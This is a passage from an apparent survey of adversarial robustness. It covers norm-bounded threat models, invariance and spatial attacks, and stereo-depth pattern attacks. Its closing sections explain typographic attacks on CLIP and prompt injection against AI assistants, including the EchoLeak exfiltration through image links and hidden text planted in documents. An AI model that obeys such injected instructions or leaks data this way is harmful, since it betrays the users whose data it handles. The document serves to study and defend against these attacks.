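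The measurement would be hard even with full access. A multimodal model that samples its words at random violates RobustBench's condition that the output involve no randomness. If the model also reasons at length before answering, the gradient has to pass back through a long chain of computation. An evaluator inside the company would have to average the gradient over many samples and find a way to propagate it through the reasoning, or test only the parts of the model where the gradient is reliable, such as the image encoder.

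## Checking whether a norm fits the threat

The evaluations so far take the norm and the budget as given. How relevant their results are to a particular threat depends on how well the perturbation ball matches both the set of images that a person would still label the same way and the set that the attacker could submit. The match is often poor, even for single photographs.

### The true answer can change inside the ball

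Suppose two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ have different labels, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart in the chosen norm. Then no classifier can be robustly right on both. The proof uses the image halfway between them, $m=(x_1+x_2)/2$:

$$\|m-x_1\|_p=\|m-x_2\|_p=\tfrac{1}{2}\|x_1-x_2\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

Every pixel of $m$ lies between two valid values, so $m$ is a valid image, and it is inside both balls. A classifier that is robustly correct on $x_1$ must assign $y_1$ to $m$, and one that is robustly correct on $x_2$ must assign it $y_2$. A classifier assigns only one label to each image, so it cannot be robustly correct on both. Under L-infinity, the conflict remains when $m$ is rounded to whole pixel steps. If a pixel differs by 15 steps between the two images, its rounded midpoint is 7 steps from one value and 8 from the other, which is within a budget of 8/255.

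This error comes from the formula for robust error, not from the classifier. The midpoint $m$ has at most one true label, so the original label is wrong for $m$ in at least one of the norm balls, and the formula counts a correct answer there as a mistake. The earlier pictures of sports balls are less than 0.11 apart in L-infinity, so the proof applies to them at a budget of 0.055, half the budget that would let an attacker turn one picture into the other.

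Balls that do not overlap, like those around the handwritten digits in the earlier check, can still contain images whose true label has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, searched the ball for images that a person would relabel. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer while the true label stays the same. In an invariance attack, the true label changes and the model's answer does not:

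$$f(x')=f(x),\qquad c(x')\neq c(x),\qquad \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

A classifier that assigns every input the same label is perfectly stable but completely open to this attack. A more realistic example is a classifier for MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset, that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so an L-infinity change of just under 0.5 rarely affects the result. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a grey value of 0.49. Rounding erases these strokes, so the classifier still labels the image "1".

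Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the experiments in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their automated attack takes a test image and tries various rotations, shifts and sizes to find the closest training image of a different digit. Under L0, it keeps only the clusters of changed pixels that seem to matter, which for an 8 might mean erasing the left-hand strokes to leave a 3. Successful L0 attacks changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. Under L-infinity, it moves each pixel towards the other digit as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with unmodified digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

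| Attack on MNIST | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The figures of 55% and 21% may be a little high for the 70% rule. Jacobsen and colleagues give both in a table, but in the text they report 48 and 14 successes out of 100.

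On the images that people relabelled, robust models did worse than an undefended one. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label for seven of the 21 images (33%), and a network with adversarial training at that budget gave it for none. That sample is small, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, they also found that networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. A network trained at 0.2 was already more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance attacks at 0.3 and above.

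A robustness certificate does not solve this problem. One MNIST network comes with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, its answer matches the original label after any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. The network matched the original label on 96% of the 100 automated examples but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

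Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the data. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so a model can do well by relying on properties that people would ignore. For example, the number of bright pixels should be weak evidence that a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly good evidence, and remains so under L-infinity changes of 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

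### People at 8/255

Trouble can also arise at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which is roughly a tenth of the 0.3 and 0.4 budgets. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their network, the current CIFAR-10 leader, got wrong, and they got about 64% right on average. If people would also get the other 7,371 attacked images right, human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The researchers' projections of robust accuracy for larger networks and more data also level off near 90%.

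They then sorted the images by whether the original label still fitted. GPT-4 was the fourth labeller, and an image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image recognisable as another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

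The 90% figure does not measure human robustness, because the attack looked for changes that fool the network, and a search aimed at a person might find worse ones. The three labellers also made mistakes on the clean versions of these images, since photographs of 32 by 32 pixels can be hard to recognise. The result still means that the original label is doubtful for about 7% of the test images after an allowed perturbation, so a network could score 100% on the benchmark only by giving doubtful answers on those images.

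The problem may also grow as networks become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that images built to attack a robust network fool people more easily than images built to attack an ordinary one. To change a robust network's answer, an attack has to alter features that people also use. The label is therefore least reliable for the models at the top of the leaderboard, where differences of a point or two decide the ranking.

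### The true answer can survive far outside the ball

If a 32-by-32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel flips one column of 32 pixels between black and white, so 96 colour values change by 1. Most people would not notice the difference, but the L-infinity size of the change is 1, about 32 times the usual budget. Its L2 size is √96, or about 9.8, which is about 20 times the usual 0.5.

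Classifiers often do react to such shifts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a fixed one-pixel shift, with no search for the worst direction, changed the answers of networks of that period about 30% of the time. Training on far more data has helped. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight camera turn by shifting the crop of a larger photograph, and chose the worst one-pixel shift. The label from DINOv2, an image model trained on a very large collection of photographs, stayed the same for 93.45% of images. Its internal representation was less stable. When they used it to find the most similar of 1,300 pictures in the same class, a one-pixel shift changed the result for 38% of images, which matters to anyone who builds another system on that representation.

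Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy, which is to choose the crop by a fixed rule that depends only on its pixels. A photograph and its shifted copy then usually yield the same crop. With this rule, the label stayed the same after the shift for 98.78% of images, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

Models that answer questions about pictures have a similar weakness. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), shifting an image, or padding and cropping it, changed the answer to a multiple-choice question for 16 to 17% of images. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, often failed after shifts of a few pixels.

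Rotation does more damage. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. The attacker chooses only three numbers, so the researchers could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | One random transformation | Worst in the grid |
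|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |

Adversarial training under L-infinity gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and made models more vulnerable on MNIST. On ImageNet, rotation alone lowered accuracy to 45%. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, ImageNet accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, so the loss isn't due only to parts of the picture leaving the frame.

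The usual search methods also fail here. On ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search left 63% accuracy, while the worst of ten random guesses left 48% and the full grid left 31%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and position vary, and gradient search gets stuck on them. An evaluator who relied on gradient search would have reported about twice the true worst-case accuracy. Defences that suit the threat do help. Training on the worst of ten random transformations, then letting the network vote over several transformed copies of each image, raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 56%.

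### Patches, stickers and stripes

A sticker makes a large change to a small area. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224-by-224 photograph, and its pixels can take any value, so it exceeds any reasonable L-infinity budget. An L0 budget of 2,500 pixels would allow the patch. But L0 is only a count of changed pixels, wherever they are, so the same budget would also allow the attacker to scatter 2,500 changed pixels across the whole picture, which nobody can do with a sticker.

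Attacks on depth estimation are even harder to describe with a norm. A stereo camera finds the same point in its left and right images and measures the horizontal offset between them, called the disparity. Near objects have a large disparity and distant ones a small disparity. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, a repeating pattern gives the matching step several equally good answers. If $C(x,d)$ is the mismatch at pixel $x$ for disparity $d$, and the pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then for any whole number $k$

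$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ks)$$

Suppose a vehicle 10 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels and carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Disparities of 25 and 15 pixels fit just as well, but would put the vehicle at 8 metres and 13.3 metres.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes this attack on real equipment. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, which was enough to trigger a response such as braking. The weakness appeared in both conventional algorithms and AI models, across several sensors. Rampazzi points out that a striped fence can have the same effect without an attacker. To address the cause, the team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated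 patterns and avoid the wrong match, and modified AI models to respond differently to those patterns.

It is less clear how easily someone with a printer could carry out the attack. The Florida team says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but simply repeating a pattern doesn't always work. In a *DepthVanish* test, a plain repeated patch at 7 metres produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, so the attack there uses patterns with an optimised structure. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers whole objects with an optimised texture, which has little effect unless the optimisation accounts for how both cameras see it. Unlike a digital perturbation, paint on a real object can't alter the left and right images independently.

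In all these cases the object's true distance stays the same, so the attack clearly causes an error. A norm would measure how strongly the stripes alter the pixels, but the size of the depth error depends on how far apart the stripes are.

### Attackers who do not need to be subtle

A norm can also fail to match what the attacker is willing to do. Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks into five action spaces by what the attacker may submit.

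| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input with changes that no person could detect | no convincing case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input with any change that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | a disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
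| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content | spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The usual norm-bounded problem is closest to the first row, which is the only row for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system that someone would attack that way. Attackers seldom have to be inconspicuous, though they may prefer to be. The people watching the pirated boxing match, for example, want the attacker to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture. If a subtle change fails, the attacker can make an obvious one or start from a different input.

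Papers on defences often motivate the bounded problem with the example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues ask what a person who wanted to cause crashes at a junction would do. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and always stops the car from reading the sign. Cars also have to cope with signs that have blown down or were never put up, so a safe car can't depend on reading every sign correctly. Even the best-known physical attack on stop signs used plainly visible stickers.

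Other common examples have similar problems. If a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, a person will just look at the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph stops the person from reading it too. Someone who wears special glasses to fool a face-recognition checkpoint still has to get past the guard, whereas a good mask would fool both the system and the guard.

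The simplest attack doesn't change the input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. This takes about 16 tries on average against a model with 93.68% clean accuracy. Most defences lower clean accuracy, which makes the attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried content-preserving attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood every L-infinity attack within its perturbation budget. When they changed only the background of each digit, by any amount, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts and required no access to the model.

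### What a small ball is still good for

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote that paper, recorded in it his disagreement with part of its argument. He argued that a standard test set rarely resembles the conditions in which a model will be used, and that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Gradient attacks find such errors. How much clean accuracy to give up then depends on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison he cites, a particular robust model was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

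The bounded problem is also convenient to study, since nobody has to relabel the attacked images. Goodfellow and his co-authors meant it as a toy problem in 2014. Jacobsen and colleagues, whose experiments show that labels can change at large budgets, still call norm-bounded robustness "a useful benchmark task". *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues that the problem is popular because it fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of any application. Researchers hoped that solutions would carry over to other threats, but by 2018 this had not happened. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best defences train directly on the bounded metric and do not seem to generalise beyond it.

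A better argument for the ball is that robustness inside it is a minimum requirement. An attacker who may make any content-preserving change to a digital image may also make a tiny one. If every perturbation in the ball preserves the true label, robust accuracy against this broader attacker cannot be higher than robust accuracy inside the ball. The argument does not cover attackers who can't set individual pixels, such as someone who puts stickers on an object. Nor does it show that a model robust inside the ball is robust against the broader attacker. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 6% accuracy under rotation had been adversarially trained under L-infinity.

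Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, defend studying the problem on similar grounds. They call it a "warmup problem" for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They argue that if networks cannot match people's judgment of what a cat looks like, they are unlikely to match it on harder matters. They estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class vary along only 10 to 20 dimensions. The network's "cat" images fill so much of the space that almost any picture has one nearby. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, but still far above the figure for photographs.

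The size of that gap depends partly on the method. Each sample starts as random noise, and the search stops as soon as the network's confidence is high enough, so a high dimension mostly reflects how little the noise had to change. The comparison with photographs also leaves out drawings, cartoons and everything else that people recognise as a cat. Still, classifying static as a cat with 90% confidence is a mistake, whatever the exact dimension.

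Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust classifiers agree with people on images outside the norm ball. They used four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They kept 1,008 pictures and asked sixty people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

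Each classifier was tested on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, and the classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority judgement of the other people who saw the same picture predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The average over all four classifiers had to be close to 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each picture always disagree about it and each person has to agree with one of them. Individual classifiers could still have scored far from 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the actual experiment, none of the four was clearly closer to people's choices than the others.

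The fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues stress that their pictures are not small perturbations of photographs, so these results do not contradict any claim about the classifiers' robustness. But classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more, so the results give engineers no reason to expect that raising robust accuracy will make a classifier judge unfamiliar images more as people do.

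### Replacing the norm

One repair is to require robustness in several balls at once, such as L1, L2 and L-infinity. This catches models that have adapted to a single norm. It doesn't fix wrong labels, because the combined set still includes any image from a single ball that people would label differently. It also leaves out rotation, unless the evaluator adds a separate limit for it. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) does this by describing rotation, shifting, scaling and cropping with six numbers and bounding their norm instead of the norm of the pixel changes. This works well for transformations that someone has thought of in advance. Engstrom and colleagues found that pixel changes and rotations do roughly additive damage when an attacker combines them, so testing each alone will overstate robustness to the combination.

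Another approach is to measure distance as people perceive it. DreamSim, for example, is a neural network tuned on a large set of human judgements about which images look alike. Such a distance can be small for a one-pixel shift and large for a missing object. But Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that neural distances are themselves open to adversarial attack. An attacker could look for an altered image that the distance network rates as almost unchanged but that a person would call something else.

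Building a distance that perfectly matches the true labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for every image, all images with the same true label are closer than all images with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

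When a norm doesn't fit the threat, no single budget is right. A budget small enough to exclude every change of label leaves out harmless changes just outside the ball, where the model can still make mistakes. A budget large enough to include those changes also includes images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in L2 distance, and so does adding random noise that hardly affects the picture. A classifier should change its prediction for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet any L2 budget that includes one includes the other.

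Contests with unrestricted examples use no distance measure. Tom Brown and colleagues proposed one in 2018 for models that distinguish birds from bicycles. Attackers may submit any picture that human judges agree shows one or the other, including rotated images, images with patches and new photographs. The model may decline to answer when it is unsure, but a single confident mistake defeats it. Because people label the submitted pictures, the model is not penalised over a label that no longer fits the image. This labelling takes human labour; Reznik and colleagues needed 10,080 judgements for 1,008 pictures. Contests are better at exposing weak defences than at ranking good ones, because the outcome depends on how hard the attackers try and an unbeaten model may only have attracted little effort.

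Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called Projected Displacement, which accounts for a perturbation's direction as well as its size. For a given image, they take training images from other classes and treat the direction towards each one as unsafe. A perturbation has a high threat if it has a large component along any unsafe direction. Suppose an image has two pixels and every image of another class differs from it only in the first. Changing the second pixel by 0.9 then carries no threat, while changing the first by 0.3 does, although the change to the second pixel is three times larger in every Lp norm with $p\ge1$.

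Muthukumar and colleagues demonstrate the measure on a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and heavy saturation, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255, leave the fruit recognisable, while a fourth change of the same size turns the picture into one of a different class. The measure gives the fourth change a higher threat score than the other three. In tests on ImageNet, it was competitive with DreamSim at separating safe changes from unsafe ones, and it needs no trained network. The set of changes below a given threat level is also convex, which makes it practical to project back onto the set after each step of a search. This allowed them to adapt AutoAttack to the measure and test models from RobustBench.

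Projected Displacement is the easiest of these repairs to substitute into an existing evaluation, but its measure of danger is based on the training images. If those images do not represent some way of changing the true label, the measure can rate that change as safe. This might happen with MNIST, whose tidy digits may contain nothing like the grey strokes of an invariance attack. The measure still requires a starting image, so it cannot score a spam picture that the attacker made from scratch.

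## When the attacker adds content

Some attackers leave the original content unchanged and add something for the model to read. An attacker might place a handwritten note beside an object as false evidence of what a picture shows, or send an email containing commands for the AI assistant that will process it. Both attacks are forms of content injection, and neither fits a threat model that assumes small changes to the input.

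### Words that override a picture

CLIP, an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and captions on the internet. It converts an image into one list of numbers and a phrase into another, and training made the two lists more similar when the phrase was the image's caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. In training, it also learned to read words that appear in pictures.

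Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that some of CLIP's neurons respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One responds to spiders, Spider-Man and the written word "spider". A written word and a picture of the thing therefore raise the same internal value, and the later stages of the model can't distinguish between them. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could make the model label it a piggy bank.

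*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measured how often this works with an automated test that pasted a word at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack counted as a success if the model ranked the attacker's chosen class first on the altered image but not on the clean one.

| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
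| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a success rate of 97%. Without any added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The attack success rates are for words that Goh and colleagues chose because they worked, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. They found the words by looking at what individual neurons respond to and by trying short class names, without computing a gradient. An attacker who knows that the model responds to text in images can also try words this way, using a pen and paper.

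*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a handwritten sticky note naming something else, such as "taxi" next to a clock. Each model chose between the object and the word on the note. For comparison, the researchers painted over the writing in a copy of each photograph.

| Model | Accuracy with the writing covered | Accuracy with the writing visible |
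|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336, trained by OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP and the smaller LLaVA model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually chose the word on the note. Across 99 models of CLIP's type, the notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and larger notes did more damage. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the last two rows may understate how well current systems do. But nobody chose the notes to fool a particular model, so the figures are averages over ordinary words, not robust accuracies. An attacker can choose both the words and their position. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes an earlier attack, SceneTAP, which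 uses a language model to plan text that suits the scene and put it where it is most likely to mislead.

Training data strongly affects this weakness. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models with the same architecture but different training sets, and their accuracy with the notes visible ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. A model trained only on the images that an existing CLIP model had matched most closely to their captions scored 71.2%, while one trained on the unfiltered collection scored 88.7%. A likely reason is that CLIP gives high scores to images that contain the words of their captions, so the filter kept the examples from which a model learns to rely on writing.

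### Instructions in what an assistant reads

A language model that works as an assistant receives one sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched. Markers show where each part begins and ends, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) explains that they do not enforce the separation. Ordinary software can give data and commands separate channels, but the model processes everything together, so it can treat text in a document as a request from the user. Prompt injection attacks exploit this to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

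In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the chat. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, date the first systematic documentation of this to May 2022 and credit it to Preamble, the company they work for. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, described the indirect version, in which the attacker plants text in material the model will read, without ever talking to the model. In one of their demonstrations, the user only had to open Microsoft's Bing Chat on a web page containing hidden text, which made the assistant try to coax the user into revealing their name and pass it to the attacker through a link.

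EchoLeak, an attack that the security company Aim Security demonstrated and disclosed in June 2025, showed the same weakness in a widely used office product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email, which the employee doesn't need to open. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential documents and follows the instructions in the email. It puts confidential information into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sends that information to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed these because they seemed to address the human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

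McHugh and colleagues report that some researchers used indirect injection on AI reviewing systems by hiding prompts in their own academic papers to get favourable assessments.

These attacks seldom need gradients. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks published by October 2025. In 28 of them, the attacker had no access to the model's parameters. In 16, a person wrote the attack from a template, and 14 used an automated search, which Wang and colleagues think evaluators neglect. A defence that blocks familiar templates may have no effect on text that an algorithm has optimised against it, and many image defences failed against optimised attacks in this way in 2018.

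### Why distance is the wrong measure

Adding text is rarely a small change. If Goh and colleagues' overlays change 7% of the colour values in a 224-by-224 photograph by 0.5 each, the change has an L2 norm of about 51. An L-infinity perturbation of the same photograph at the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 has an L2 norm of at most 6.09. When an attacker writes an email from scratch, there is no original from which to measure a change.

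Distance can also greatly understate a change, as it does with hidden text. White letters on a white page change no pixels, so the page looks the same to a person and the perturbation has size zero under every norm. But an assistant that extracts the text from the file receives every word. Wang and colleagues found attempts to make the injected content hard to notice in 27 of the 37 attack papers. Attackers hide the content by choosing where and how to write it, and a hidden passage can be any length.

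The model is not necessarily unstable either, since instability means giving a different answer when nothing that matters has changed. Injected text is a change that matters, and the model may have read it perfectly. Westerhoff and colleagues found that multimodal models with larger language models tended to resist the sticky notes better and also did better on separate tests of reading text in images. The LLaVA models in the table share one image encoder, the CLIP model in the first row, so the improvement from 39.5% to 84.9% must come from what happens after the encoder. But better reading can also make matters worse. McHugh and colleagues cite an early benchmark, BIPIA, on which more capable models followed injected instructions in text more often.

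An assistant would be useless if its output never changed with its input. Someone who asks for a summary of an email wants the summary to change when the email does. The assistant has to treat the whole email as information, without following any commands in it.

Whether an action is an error depends on who asked for it. If a user writes "Summarise this email, then delete it" and the email contains only a greeting, deleting the email is correct. If the user writes only "Summarise this email" and the phrase "then delete it" is at the end of the email, deleting the email is an error. Moving that phrase from the user's message to the email changes the correct behaviour, even though the two inputs contain the same words and any reasonable edit distance between them would be small. Conversely, replacing a 2,000-word email with another one changes almost every token but leaves the user's task unchanged.

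Pictures raise the same problem. The attack phrases in the sticky-note photographs include "no left turn". A driving system should obey those words on an official sign but ignore them on a note stuck to a lamp post. The correct response depends on whether the person who put the words there was entitled to, which a distance between images can't capture because it measures only how much the pixels differ.

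### Is a label just a bounded L0 change?

A defender of the norm-bounded formulation can reply that an overlay is a bounded perturbation under L0, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes. A label of 300 by 50 pixels covers 15,000 pixels, or 1.5% of a 1000 by 1000 photograph, so an L0 ball with a 1.5% budget contains every label of that size. Goh and colleagues describe the area of their overlays as an L0 norm. The formula would not have to change, and existing L0 attacks could search for the worst label.

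This works for some questions. If a dog fills most of the photograph and the question is what animal it shows, changing 1.5% of the pixels will almost never make the original label wrong, so a model that answers "pizza" has made an error. Most tests with written words use questions of this kind.

A limit on the number of changed pixels can fail to preserve the correct answer when that answer occupies a small part of the picture. For example, if a model is asked what the apples cost at a market stall, and a digit on the price tag measures 30 by 40 pixels, the attacker can replace it with any other digit by changing at most 1,200 pixels. A budget of 15,000 pixels would allow twelve such replacements, or the repainting of a whole road sign of 120 by 120 pixels in a street scene. The price or speed limit shown in the picture has then really changed, so a model that reads the new one is right.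 The bounded formula still uses the old label, so the model's answer counts as an error.

A smaller budget doesn't help. It would have to be below 1,200 pixels to stop the attacker from replacing the digit, and that would also rule out the 15,000-pixel label the budget was meant to cover. Pixel count ranks the two changes in the wrong order, because the harmless-looking change to the tag is smaller but is the one that changes the correct answer.

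Someone could save the formula by adding a condition, for example that the attacker may paint anywhere except on the price tag and the road signs. That is a sensible threat model, but once the condition specifies which parts of the picture the attacker controls, there is little reason to count pixels. When the attacker inserts instructions into text, counting the inserted words has the same fault, and it also leaves out whether the attacker has the authority to give those instructions.

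### Doing the user's task whatever the content

The division suggests a different property to ask for. Let $u$ be the user's request together with everything else the attacker cannot touch, and let $c$ be the untrusted content, such as a web page or an incoming email. Let $F(u,c)$ be what the system does, including any actions it takes. The system is robust for the request $u$ if

$$\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C}:\qquad F(u,c)\in G(u,c)\quad\text{and}\quad F(u,c)\notin B$$

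The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the attacker could put in the untrusted part, $G(u,c)$ contains the outcomes that properly complete the user's task given content $c$, and $B$ contains the outcomes the attacker wants and the user has not authorised. In words, the system does the user's task and not the attacker's, whatever content from $\mathcal{C}$ it receives.

Like the bounded problem, this is a worst case over everything the attacker may do, but it has no starting point, norm or budget. The threat model limits where the attacker can write instead of how much. The problem also has no fixed label $y$, because the right outcome may depend on $c$. For example, if the user asks for a summary of new messages and one of them demands a payment, $G$ includes summaries that mention the demand, and $B$ includes making the payment.

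AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, tests the two conditions separately. It has 97 user tasks in simulated settings such as email and online banking, and 629 security tests that each pair a user task with an attacker's goal. In the banking setting, the user might ask the assistant to pay a bill that contains the attacker's instructions to send the money elsewhere. A program checks the final state of the accounts or mailboxes to see whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

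Both checks are necessary. Suppose an assistant is attacked in 100 runs. It completes only the user's task in 70, both tasks in 10, only the attacker's in 5 and neither in 15. The attack success rate is 15% and the assistant completes the user's task in 80% of runs, but the property holds in only 70%. An assistant that stopped work whenever it saw anything odd could reduce the attack success rate to zero and still be useless.

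The laboratories' latest published results come from other tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic released that model in late 2025. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives later Gray Swan results for two of the model's successors.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
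|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

A single-attempt success rate is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 38% of the time, and at least once in a hundred 99% of the time. The measured rate for a hundred attempts was much lower, at 63%, which suggests that some test cases resisted nearly every attack and others were easy to break. The improvement since then looks large, but the two rounds of testing may have used different attacks.

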